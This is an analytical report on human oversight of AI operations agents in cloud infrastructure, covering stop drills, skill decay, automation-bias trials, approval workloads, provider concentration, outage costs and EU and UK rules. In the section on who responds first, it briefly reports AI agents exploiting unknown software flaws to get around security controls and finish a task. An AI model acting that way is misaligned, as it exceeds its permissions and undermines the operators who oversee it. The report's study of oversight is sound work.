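If operators succeed in reaching and stopping the system in ten drills out of ten, the 95% lower confidence bound on their success rate is 74%. Raising that bound to 95% takes 59 consecutive successes, or almost 15 years of quarterly drills, and the system will have changed many times by then. Drills are more useful for finding particular defects, such as an expired password or a login page that needs the failed DNS, than for estimating reliability.

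An operator could test an AI agent in the same way, first on a copy of the system. Staff would switch the agent off halfway through a repair and record how long it took to stop, how many of its commands ran afterwards, and how long an engineer needed to list every change it had made. In a second test, they would cut the agent's connection to its model without warning and measure how long it took to restore service without the agent.

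## Keeping operators able to judge and decide

An engineer who can reach a failing system still has to diagnose the fault and choose a safe remedy. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation makes both tasks harder for the people who supervise it. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, but engineers who supervise operations agents may face the same difficulty.

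### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to an operator, who must monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge saw problems with both duties.

Operators learn the skills they need to take over by controlling a process and seeing the results, and they find this knowledge harder to recall the less they use it. After years of only supervising, an expert may perform like a beginner. Yet operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal operation. They also don't know the current state of the process well enough. In manually controlled plants, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn it, but in an emergency there is no time for that.

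Monitoring is harder than it looks. Experiments have shown that even motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Alarms are therefore needed to detect these events, and someone must then notice if an alarm fails. An operator also cannot check each decision of a computer that works faster and weighs more data, and so can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

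The first automated plants relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because operators rarely step in. Plants with frequent alarms are an exception, since operators get practice by responding to the alarms.

A cloud team could quickly lose practice at handling incidents if an agent resolved most of them. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes an AWS team whose eight engineers handled 232 incidents in 17 weeks, an average of 29 each. If an agent resolved 90% of such incidents alone (an assumed figure), each engineer would handle about three over the same period, and those would tend to be the hardest.

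### Evidence that unused skills weaken

Medicine offers some of the closest evidence. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a study of colonoscopy at several centres. After doctors began using AI to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, their detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This fits Bainbridge's argument, but the study was observational, so differences between patients or less effort by doctors could also explain some of the fall.

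Studies of pilots offer some evidence on how practice affects skill. Among 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flight experience did. A simulator study found that pilots who relied on automation kept their control skills better than the mental skills that manual flight requires. Neither study randomly assigned pilots to years of automated or manual flying, so other factors could explain the results.

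The second result matters more for cloud operations, where engineers need to recognise faults but rarely need fine timing or a steady hand. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) describes how an engineer who has seen a type of fault before can go straight to the likely cause, while a newcomer has to investigate from first principles. That ability probably depends on practice, much as a pilot's mental skills do.

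Other parts of the argument apply less well to cloud operations. Cloud engineers do not usually watch a screen for hours, because they are alerted to problems. They can often consult colleagues and written repair guides (runbooks), and Google reports that good runbooks cut average repair time to about a third. But an engineer woken at night knows even less about the system's current state than someone in a control room, and cloud systems change so often that engineers' knowledge can become outdated even if they forget nothing.

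Employers may also have little reason to pay for practice while the automation works well. In a model by Gan and Gan, an organisation with a very good automated checker stops routine practice. It detects 99.3% of errors in normal operation but only 21.5% when the checker first fails. With a weaker checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. These figures illustrate the incentive and are not measurements of real teams.

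### When the AI gives a wrong answer

People whose skills are intact can still make poor decisions because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's advice too readily or to miss problems it does not flag. Earlier research cited by Gan and Gan found this bias in both experts and beginners, and training or instructions did not prevent it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

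*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the most relevant trial. Bono, a Microsoft employee, tested the company's agent for judging whether reported emails are malicious. He randomly assigned 167 security analysts to three groups. One worked without AI, one saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and one received emails in the agent's order without knowing that the agent had set it. Each analyst judged 25 emails. For two of these, Bono had replaced the agent's correct verdict with a wrong one, supported by a plausible reason.

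| Email and agent's verdict | Analyst's decision | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent correct | Called it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, agent correct | Called it harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, agent called it malicious | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, agent called it harmless | Called it harmless | 46% | 17% |

The differences in the second and fourth rows were statistically significant. Analysts therefore seem to have trusted the agent mainly when it told them there was nothing to worry about. The equivalent mistake in operations would be to accept an agent's claim that an alert is a false alarm.

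Each analyst saw only one malicious email that the agent had wrongly cleared, and Bono had told the group with AI that such verdicts were 95% correct. Judging a phishing email also differs from diagnosing a cloud fault, where an engineer can run further tests. The trial is good evidence that professionals can defer to a wrong AI verdict, but they could do so more or less often in cloud incidents.

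Heavy delegation may also reduce people's understanding of the work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals using a coding agent on a data-science task with a hidden trap. Eleven of the 20 submissions contained the error the trap was designed to provoke. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid work. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions, but finished less in the 30 minutes allowed. The sample is small, but an engineer under pressure to restore a service faces a similar choice between speed and understanding.

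### Engineers using AI on real and simulated faults

AI can also make people more accurate. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, tested another Microsoft assistant with 181 freelance administrators diagnosing login and device problems in a simulated company. Those with the assistant scored 34.5% higher and took 29.8% less time after an adjustment for accuracy. Less experienced administrators seemed to gain more accuracy, but the difference could have been due to chance. The trial included no deliberately wrong answers, so it measured the benefit of a generally helpful assistant but not the harm from trusting a bad one.

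Users also overestimated how much time the assistant saved. It saved 18 minutes on average, but 42% of them thought it had saved them more than 30. The time savings in *ARGUS* (2026) may be overestimated too, because they are users' own estimates. Six practitioners thought an AI diagnosis saved 20 to 30 minutes on unfamiliar faults and two to five on routine ones. One of them skipped a habitual check because the AI had already named the cause, which saves time if the diagnosis is right but also removes a chance to catch a wrong one.

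The AWS study followed engineers in live operation. Its agent read each new ticket, searched the runbooks and logs, and usually posted a diagnosis within a minute. D'Antonio and Xie report that incidents were resolved faster, but their weekly figures do not show a lasting improvement. Alarm tickets stayed open for an average of 4.2 days in the first phase and 4.7 in the second. The study had no control group and did not measure time to diagnosis, so it cannot establish whether the agent helped the engineers or slowed them down.

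It does show the agent failing to help with a fault that no runbook covered. An internal software library caused the fault, the agent offered a loosely related guide, and the engineer found the cause by intuition. The practitioners in *ARGUS* may have gained most on unfamiliar faults because those faults were new to them but not to the AI. Bainbridge's argument concerns faults that are new to both.

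Wrong diagnoses are common enough for an engineer's judgement to matter. At the Chinese video company Kuaishou, an AI system identified both the faulty service and the type of failure in 82% of 483 emergency incidents, according to *KRCA* (2026), and missed one or both in about 87. Before its deployment, staff took an average of 52 minutes to locate a cause. The paper does not report how often staff accepted a wrong answer from the system or how long they then took to recover. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) describes a related gap in the open-source AI tools it examined, which lack a controlled comparison with the same work done without AI.

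### How approval becomes a formality

Requiring a person to approve each action looks like a strong safeguard, but it depends on the time available. Suppose an engineer needs an average of five minutes to check a proposal, and n proposals arrive per hour at random. The share of the engineer's time spent on reviews, and the average wait before a review starts, are:

$$\rho = \frac{5n}{60} \qquad W = 5 \times \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\ \text{minutes}$$

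The second formula comes from the simplest standard model of a queue, in which some reviews take much longer than others.

| Proposals per hour | Time spent reviewing | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 1.7 minutes |
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes |
| 9 | 75% | 15 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 55 minutes |
| 12 or more | 100% | Keeps growing |

Total reviewing time grows in proportion to the number of proposals, but the wait for review grows much faster. An engineer who needs five minutes per proposal can keep up with 12 or more an hour only by checking less carefully. At 60 an hour, each proposal gets one minute, which is too little for approval to be a meaningful check.

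Kuaishou's system handles more than 2,000 alerts a day. It only diagnoses faults, but if each alert led to one proposed action, reviewing them carefully at five minutes each would take 167 hours a day, or seven reviewers on duty at all times. One person working all 24 hours would have 43 seconds per proposal.

Approval can also become a formality when reviewers have plenty of time. If 99 proposals out of 100 are right, someone who approves everything will be right 99% of the time and may see no reason to check more carefully. An operator can test for this by adding wrong proposals to a simulated queue, as Bono did with emails. If engineers approve the wrong proposals as often as the right ones, the review delays changes without protecting against errors.

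### Risk classes, plans and later review

Operators can reduce their workload by reviewing fewer decisions or reviewing them at a different stage. The table shows four methods applied to 2,000 proposed actions a day, with invented figures for how the work divides.

| Method | What people review | Hours a day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | 2,000 actions, 5 minutes each | 167 | Reviewers run out of time or attention |
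| By risk class | The riskiest 200, 5 minutes each | 17 | A wrongly classified action gets no review |
| By plan | 400 plans of five actions, 10 minutes each | 67 | Conditions may change during the plan |
| Afterwards | A random 100, 5 minutes each | 8 | Any harm has already happened |

Approval by risk class saves the most time before an action takes place. Microsoft lets Azure SRE Agent customers send different kinds of incident to different response plans, whose authority ranges from gathering information to taking corrective action. But the classification has to be right. Rogers' risk algorithm had lowered the risk rating of the upgrade that took down its network, and researchers who tried to label agents' tools by reversibility often disagreed.

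Bono's trial gives a rough idea of how much analysts can miss by skipping a class. He recommends that they review only the emails the agent calls malicious. Suppose 100 of 500 emails are malicious and the agent flags 80 of them. On his figures, analysts who see only flagged emails catch about 70. If they also read the 400 unflagged ones, they catch about 11 more, but the extra reading takes about 12 hours. (The paper labels its reading times as seconds, but its totals make sense only in minutes.) Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on the damage a missed email can do. The same applies to alerts that an agent dismisses.

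Approving a whole plan lets an engineer concentrate on the diagnosis. This could be useful because Clark and colleagues found that an agent that has settled on a wrong cause tends to interpret later evidence as support for it. A reviewer who sees five separate commands may find each one reasonable and never ask whether the diagnosis behind them is right. The plan should state what result would make the agent stop, since the approval covers only the conditions the engineer considered.

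Later review suits actions that the operator can easily reverse. If 1% of actions are faulty, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one faulty action, so a daily sample would soon reveal the problem. Later review cannot restore a deleted database, but deletions are rare enough for a person to approve each one beforehand. In the Kiro case, a second approval was reportedly missing.

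No published trial appears to compare these methods in cloud operations. The calculations support individual approval for rare, irreversible actions and sampling for common, reversible ones. Where to draw the line between the two depends on error rates that operators have not published.

### Who should respond first

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) wants agents to respond to every alert and page a person only when they are stuck. He argues that companies set high thresholds for alerts because waking an engineer is expensive. If agents could investigate cheaply, companies could monitor small changes that they now ignore, such as a slight rise in response times, and catch faults earlier. The agent would dismiss false alarms, giving its reasons, and fix simple problems. For other problems, it would present evidence and propose a code change for an engineer to accept or reject. Tane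 is building a product to do this, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a working example in which Claude responds first when software builds and deployments fail. These failures often occur before a change reaches users, so Claude's mistakes usually do less harm than mistakes in a live network would.

Hochstein fears an incident in which agents make matters worse with failed repairs, and people could end up fighting them for control. As an example of unexpected behaviour, he cites a security incident in which AI agents used previously unknown software flaws to get around security controls and finish their task. He notes that a colleague who acted like that would not keep the job for long. People know roughly how their colleagues think, but he expects AI agents to become even less predictable as models improve.

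Human intervention often depends on whether an agent can detect that it is stuck. The AWS agent had instructions to defer to engineers when it had low confidence in an answer to a customer, but it sometimes gave irrelevant advice about unfamiliar faults. Microsoft lets its agent retry an investigation up to a set limit before calling a person. A fixed limit does not rely on the agent's judgement, but the retries delay help in the incidents where people are needed.

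Tane suggests a two-week test. A team gives an agent read access, lets it post its conclusions about the team's noisiest alert before any engineer looks, and counts how often the engineers find something the agent missed. This would be an easy way to find out whether the agent can dismiss false alarms, but it would reveal little about how the agent handles rare, severe faults. Engineers who have read the agent's answer may also agree with it too readily, so the test would be better if they recorded their own diagnosis first.

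Average repair time would not settle the disagreement either. Suppose an agent shortens 95 incidents by 20 minutes each and prolongs five others. It saves 1,900 minutes on the 95, which would be cancelled out if the other five each lasted 380 minutes longer. If each of those five affected 100 times as many users, less than four extra minutes per incident would cancel out the time saved for users. Both men could therefore be right about how agents behave and still disagree about whether to use them first.

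The deciding evidence would come from faults that neither the agent nor the engineers had seen before. Researchers could create these on a copy of a service and compare teams in which the agent responds first, a person responds first, or both start together. They would need to measure how often the agent called for help before changing anything, how long engineers then took to understand the situation, and how much harm users would have suffered. Tane's case would be stronger if agents reliably called for help early, and Hochstein's if the worst incidents became longer even while the average incident became shorter.

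### Practices that may preserve skill

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift. A cloud team could reserve some routine incidents for engineers to diagnose without AI, with the agent ready to help if they took too long. On the AWS team, reserving one in five of the incidents an agent could resolve would give each engineer about five incidents in 17 weeks, on top of the three the agent could not handle. Users might wait longer for some repairs, so the team would choose incidents with little impact.

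Other industries require regular practice. According to Gan and Gan, American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter to keep an active licence. Those who fall short need 40 hours under supervision before they can return. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. The pilot studies support the idea behind such rules but do not establish how much practice is enough. A cloud engineer who spent seven shifts only approving an agent's proposals would gain little relevant experience. Google's reliability engineers, as mentioned earlier, would rather limit the agents than preserve manual skills.

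Operators can practice on simulated incidents without delaying real repairs. Gan and Gan cite medical research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. Cloud teams could use the kind of test environment that researchers use for AI agents. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, but trainers can choose one that is unknown to the trainee. She recommended teaching general ways of solving problems, because procedures cannot cover every event.

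Explanations that show evidence are the least certain of these remedies. *JustDiag!* (2026) presents an AI diagnosis with its evidence, alternatives and remaining uncertainty, but warns that engineers may still trust it too much. In Bono's trial, false reasons accompanied the wrong verdicts, and nearly half the analysts missed the malicious email. The trial did not test verdicts without reasons, so it cannot show whether the explanations helped or made the deception worse. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) suggests that even a study with about ten participants could show whether operators notice a well-written but wrong explanation, though the paper does not include such a study.

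Explanations might also affect what people learn. D'Antonio and Xie report, without having measured it, that new team members learned procedures faster by following the agent's steps. Bainbridge suspected that operators might remember less when a display is so clear that they do not have to think about it. A team could test for these effects by having new engineers diagnose simulated faults without AI when they join and again after six months. It could then compare those who had worked with the agent in between with those who had not.

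## Dependence on a few providers, and the rules that address it

Most of the organisations hit by the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 could not repair it, because the fault was in Microsoft's network. The outage affected institutions that had little in common except their reliance on Microsoft. IBTimes Australia reports that some British hospitals cancelled operations, a Toronto hospital network declared an infrastructure emergency, and courts in Singapore and the Philippines had problems.

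### How many services share a provider

The most recent figures are for the third quarter of 2026, when Amazon took 26% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, a total of 61%. They come from the market analysts Synergy Research Group, cited in The Quint's *Why Stricter Regulation Is Key For India's Growing Digital Economy* (2026). These shares of spending do not show how many services would stop if one provider failed, because a company that rents thousands of processors counts for more than a thousand small shops. They also leave out email and office software, the market in which the November outage happened.

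W3Techs, which surveys the technology behind websites, found in late 2025 that about 20% of them used Cloudflare to deliver or protect their pages. For the 100,000 most popular sites, Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal (2020), in *Analyzing Third Party Service Dependencies in Modern Web Services*, identified each site's suppliers of DNS, content delivery and security certificates, and checked whether it had an alternative. They found that 89% of the sites critically depended on at least one outside supplier, meaning that they had no backup for it. The study's percentages are too old to be a good guide to 2026, but it also measured indirect dependence, which market shares leave out.

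A site depends indirectly on a company when one of its suppliers does. Take 1,000 invented websites, of which 300 use DNS company D and 400 use content-delivery company C, with 100 using both. If C also relies on D for its own DNS, the number of sites that a failure at D can affect is:

$$300 + 400 - 100 = 600$$

Only 300 of the sites have a contract with D, and the operators of the other 300 may not know it exists. Kashaf and colleagues found that such indirect dependencies multiplied the reach of some providers by up to 25. Their method uses only what is visible from outside a site, so it can detect the site's DNS servers but not a private database or login service that two companies rent from the same cloud.

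### Two suppliers with one weak point

The Quint gives the example of a bank that keeps copies of its database in Mumbai and Hyderabad. The distance protects the data from a fire or flood at one site, but if staff at both offices log in through the same password system, a failure of that system can lock them out of both copies. Government departments can have the same problem when they hire different software companies that all rent computing power from the same cloud provider.

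A company can also create a shared weak point itself. It may buy DNS service from two providers so that resolvers can query one if the other is down. But if one program sends the records to both, a wrong or empty record will reach both. The second provider protects against an outage at the first but not against a fault like the one in AWS's DNS automation. Similarly, two AI agents from different vendors may use the same underlying model, which exposes their operator to shared errors as well as shared outages.

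Some of these links become obvious only during an outage. According to ITPro's *The latest Microsoft outage won’t be the last*, many firms could not open their incident response plans in November because they had stored them in a Microsoft service. To find such links in advance, a company has to trace what each supplier depends on, including its login system, DNS and support channel, and then do the same for that supplier's suppliers. Providers may not disclose all their dependencies, which change as they update their systems.

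### What outage surveys count

The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, publishes a yearly analysis of outages. *Microsoft disruption exposes risks of relying on single provider* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the 2026 edition lists power failures as the leading cause of data-centre disruption. The analysis also attributes some outages involving human error to staff not following established procedures. Around two-thirds of publicly reported outages over the previous nine years involved outside providers of computing or data-centre services.

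That last figure does not show that outside providers are less reliable. It leaves out failures that companies kept quiet, as do public counts of incidents involving AI agents, and a researcher would have to compare it with the share of all services that outside providers run.

The finding about power also concerns different failures from those in the outage reports described earlier. A survey of data centres counts physical failures at many sites, most of them small. The large cloud outages of 2025 and 2026 were mostly software failures, and each affected many sites at once.

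### Where the $7 billion figure comes from

The best-known estimate of the November outage's cost, roughly $7 billion, comes from Anderson Economic Group, a consulting firm that also estimates the costs of strikes. Antena 3's *Las 18 horas de desconexión de Microsoft* explains part of the method. The firm started with about 430 million users and assumed that most suffered only inconvenience. It calculated that up to 26 million on Thursday and 51 million on Friday had their work interrupted badly enough to cause an economic loss. Together that makes 77 million user-days, so the total implies an average loss of:

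$$\frac{\$7\text{ billion}}{77\text{ million}} \approx \$91 \text{ per user per day}$$

Both factors are uncertain. The 430 million is the number of people who use Microsoft 365, and nobody outside Microsoft could count how many lost access or for how long. The share whose work stopped, 6% on Thursday and 12% on Friday, is a judgement. If half of those people caught up the following week, the lasting loss would be nearer $3.5 billion. But an average based on lost working time may miss the harm from a late cancer referral. Patrick Anderson, who runs the firm, called the figure a starting point and said the full extent was unknown.

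The breakdown by country raises another doubt. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reports the firm's estimate that the Microsoft outage and the FAA's nationwide ground stop together cost the United States $6.1 billion. The ground stop cost $1.9 billion in all, so at least $4.2 billion, or 60%, of the Microsoft loss fell on the United States. But the outage ran from late Thursday morning to late Friday morning in New York and covered nearly all of Friday's working day in Europe. Higher American wages and heavier use of Microsoft 365 might explain the high American share, but the published figures do not show whether they do.

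Other figures for the same outage measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Why it differs from the total loss |
|---|---|---|
| About $7 billion | Losses of employers and users | Depends on assumed interruptions |
| Below $100 million to $700 million | Losses that insurers may pay | Many policies do not cover this kind of outage |
| More than $200 million to almost $500 million | Revenue that Microsoft expects to lose | Mostly credits to customers under their contracts |

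*Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) reports three estimates. The analytics company CyberCube thought losses would most likely be below $100 million, with a cautious upper limit of $350 million. The rating agency Morningstar DBRS estimated $300 million to $500 million, and the broker Acrisure estimated $700 million. Many policies pay only if they cover technical failures at an outside supplier, and only after a waiting period, commonly eight to 12 hours. According to Deloitte India in Business Today's *One cyberattack, thousands of claims* (2026), the underlying difficulty is that insurers have few past claims to learn from and companies report incidents inconsistently.

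Microsoft's figure is the most reliable because it comes from the company that owes the credits. Infobae's *Microsoft estimó que la caída de Outlook le costará* (2026) reports it from a talk to investors by Judson Althoff, who runs the commercial business. The figure also allows a rough check on one part of Anderson's analysis. He had calculated that Microsoft might have to refund about €726 million for each day of disruption, though he expected some customers not to ask. Microsoft's figure for an outage of almost 24 hours was well below that. Adding the three rows together would count some losses twice, because a credit or an insurance payment moves a loss from the customer to someone else.

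Earlier estimates varied even more. After the AWS outage of October 2025, the head of the monitoring company Catchpoint expected a cost in the hundreds of billions of dollars, while the design agency Tenscope put the losses of eight companies at about $75 million an hour, according to PC Gamer's *Estimates on the financial impact of yesterday's AWS outage*. Over 14.5 hours, Tenscope's rate would come to about $1.1 billion. Its figure for Amazon alone, $72,831,050 an hour, equals Amazon's 2024 revenue of $638 billion divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, so it counts all of Amazon's worldwide sales during the outage as permanently lost.

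Another method is to compare events. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. *Microsoft IT outage could cost over $1 billion* (Nam, 2024) reports that Anderson expected the cost to be well over $1 billion, because an earlier hack of a supplier to car dealers had cost that much and the new event affected far more people. The insurer Parametrix estimated $5.4 billion for the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, and perhaps $15 billion worldwide, according to Semafor's *CrowdStrike’s IT outage costs companies over $5B* (2024). Such figures can separate a costly outage from a trivial one, but they are too rough to rank outages of similar size or to calculate how much a safeguard is worth.

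### When the EU AI Act applies to operations agents

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. This infrastructure includes cloud, DNS, data-centre and content-delivery services. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

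An agent that repairs a cloud service clearly works in critical digital infrastructure, but it is less clear whether the agent is a *safety component*. The act defines this as a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. For critical infrastructure, Recital 55, part of the act's explanatory introduction, narrows this to systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. One example is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The recital excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

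On this reading, most of the agents described in earlier sections are probably outside the high-risk category.

| AI system | Probable position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Controls fire alarms in a data centre | High-risk | The recital gives this example |
| Ranks routers by likelihood of a fault | Outside | Helps to restore service and has no separate safety function |
| Rolls back a faulty shop or payment release | Outside | A failure costs money but does not normally endanger people or property |
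| Detects intruders and does nothing else | Outside | Used only for cybersecurity |
| Reroutes traffic on a network that carries emergency calls | Uncertain | Ordinary traffic control, but its failure could endanger lives |

In the last case, the agent seems to fall outside the recital's description, because rerouting traffic is part of running a network. But the definition also covers components whose failure endangers people, and the Rogers outage left many Canadians unable to call for help. A recital guides interpretation but cannot override the act's articles, so a regulator could argue that the definition covers the agent. No enforcement case can settle the question until the duties apply.

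If an agent counts as high-risk, Article 14 requires its maker to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override it, and stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state, which is stricter than cutting its power. The article also mentions automation bias. A company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

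Article 14 requires human oversight to match the risk, the context and the degree of autonomy. It does not require a person to approve every action, so a system that makes small, reversible changes of pre-approved types could comply. These duties do not apply to an agent outside the high-risk category, even if it can interrupt a service that millions of people use. The operator then has to consult the rules on resilience.

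### What resilience rules require

The resilience rules apply to the service, whatever technology controls it.

| Rule | Who has duties | Main requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU) | Cloud, DNS, data-centre and content-delivery companies, among others | Control changes, keep backups, report serious incidents | National laws were due by October 2024 |
| DORA (EU) | Financial firms and their critical technology suppliers | Record contracts, test systems, plan exits; accept oversight | Applies since January 2025 |
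| Critical third parties regime (UK) | Suppliers that the Treasury designates | Test resilience, assess themselves, report major incidents | First designations took effect in July 2026 |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | Would add data centres, managed service providers and some of their suppliers | Report within 24 and 72 hours | Introduced in November 2025 |

**NIS2**, the EU's cybersecurity directive, comes closest to regulating an operations agent's daily work. A 2024 regulation details its requirements for cloud, DNS and similar companies, which must apply change-management procedures to software releases and configuration changes. They must document each change and, depending on the risk, test it and assess its likely effects before making it. In an emergency they may depart from the procedure, but they must record why. These duties apply whether an engineer, a script or an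 agent makes the change, so an operator that lets an agent act alone still needs a record of what the agent changed.

A company must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. An incident counts as significant if a cloud service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, a threshold the November outage would easily have met. These reports could help researchers count failures, but companies need not publish them.

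The **Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)** requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, assess whether they rely too heavily on one supplier, and have an exit plan for services that support critical functions. European authorities also oversee the most important suppliers directly, and have designated 19 of them, according to The National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026). The overseers can demand information, inspect premises and recommend changes. They can fine a supplier that refuses to cooperate with an investigation, but they cannot directly order it to follow a recommendation. As a last resort, national authorities can make financial firms suspend or end their use of the supplier's service.

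The UK's equivalent regime began on 13 July 2026 with Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Five more designations had brought the total to nine by 17 November, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). Designated companies must run resilience tests, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026). They must also keep regulators and dependent firms informed during major incidents, according to the regulators' announcement, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (Bank of England, 2026).

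This oversight covers only services important to the whole financial system, and banks remain responsible for their own backup plans. The regime gives hospitals no direct protection, though they may benefit if a provider strengthens a system they share with banks. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026) reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee welcomed the first designations and said the government might later need to designate specific AI firms. Such a designation could matter if many banks came to rely on operations agents built on one company's model.

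The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would apply beyond the financial sector. As introduced, it would extend existing security rules to large data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' computer systems, and would let regulators designate critical suppliers. It would also set reporting deadlines like those in NIS2.

### Official guidance and the reaction to November

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power lines. The guidance advises operators to understand the particular risks of AI, decide whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safes.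 It also advises against leaving safety decisions to language models. The guidance is voluntary and was not written for cloud control planes, but its advice to plan for AI failure applies there too.

The public reaction to the November outages was milder than that of some customers. British minister Luke Pollard called for "greater resilience", according to IBTimes Australia. In Australia, where the outage affected police, state governments and the domestic intelligence agency, Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke spoke of an "important relationship" with Microsoft. ChannelNews' *Monopoly Microsoft Screwed Australia Today* (2026), a strongly critical trade article, demanded a Senate inquiry. It also reports that a five-year government agreement worth more than A$1.2 billion, covering Microsoft 365 and Azure, had taken effect that July. Such a contract makes it hard for a government to change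 supplier after one outage.

The five new British designations came days after the outage, but the timing is weak evidence that the outage prompted them. The Treasury had gathered evidence before the first designations and had said in July that more would follow.

### Would more suppliers help?

After the AWS outage of October 2025, Public Citizen and other campaign groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission to review the structure of the cloud market, arguing that reliance on a few companies had made whole industries fragile (CyberScoop, *With each cloud outage, calls for government action grow louder*). Britain's competition authority has been considering whether to give Microsoft and AWS a special status that would allow closer regulation. A survey for the Open Cloud Coalition found that 71.2% of UK cloud providers thought action was urgent, but many of those companies would gain from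 limits on their largest rivals.

The economic argument is stronger than the survey. A company choosing a cloud provider weighs its own savings and outage risk. It has no reason to consider how many other organisations are making the same choice, although this determines how much of society an outage stops at once. The provider doesn't bear the full cost either. If the $7 billion estimate is roughly right, Microsoft's expected revenue loss is 3% to 7% of the damage. It also risks losing customers, but that threat is weak if switching providers is difficult.

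The Indian Express' *The Microsoft outage offers three lessons* argues against forcing a change. Running two sets of office software is expensive, and making competing clouds work together would complicate security and make it harder to assign responsibility for failures. Local providers fail too. An outage at Alibaba Cloud disrupted widely used Chinese apps in November 2023, and another affected its databases later that month. Experts quoted by CyberScoop also say there are few alternatives to the largest companies.

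Large providers may also be more reliable for each customer. The Quint cites a Bank for International Settlements study of more than 100,000 cyber incidents, in which cloud use was associated with lower costs for smaller incidents, but reliance on a dominant provider could make a rare catastrophe worse. Both findings can be true. Suppose 1,000 organisations run their own servers, and each is down for 20 hours a year at random times. If they all move to one provider that is down for five hours a year, each organisation has less downtime, but all 1,000 are down at the same time.

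| | Own servers | Shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| Hours lost per organisation | 20 | 5 |
| Total hours lost | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Organisations down at a typical moment | About 2 | None |
| Organisations down in the worst hour | A handful | 1,000 |

If harm depends only on total hours, the move cuts it by three-quarters. But a hospital whose systems fail can send its urgent patients to another hospital only if the other's systems still work. If the harm in each hour grew with the square of the number of organisations down, the shared provider would cause about 76 times as much harm. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how quickly harm grows when many services fail together. Multiplying the number of users by a fixed daily loss cannot settle this, because that method treats harm as proportional to the number of users.

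Adding a supplier can also make one organisation's service less reliable. If a company buys email from one provider and the login system for that email from another, it needs both to work. If each is down for eight hours a year, at different times, the company goes without email for 16 hours. A second supplier is a backup only if it can provide the whole service alone.

Even then, the switch has to work. Suppose a company's main provider has one eight-hour outage a year. The company's switch to a backup takes one hour and succeeds three times out of four, so the average loss falls to:

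$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 8 = 2.75 \text{ hours}$$

If mistakes in synchronising the two systems cause one extra six-hour outage a year, the total rises to 8.75 hours, and the company would have done better with one provider. Rarely used switching software is also likely to contain an undetected defect. A full duplicate makes most sense for services that must not stop, such as emergency calls, and for organisations with enough staff to test it often.

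Most organisations could start with an approved second way to send urgent messages, which costs far less than a second set of office software. In November, some Japanese trading firms fell back on fax machines, and Air India temporarily rerouted its email. HSBC reportedly had to warn staff against unauthorised channels, presumably because some were tempted to use them.

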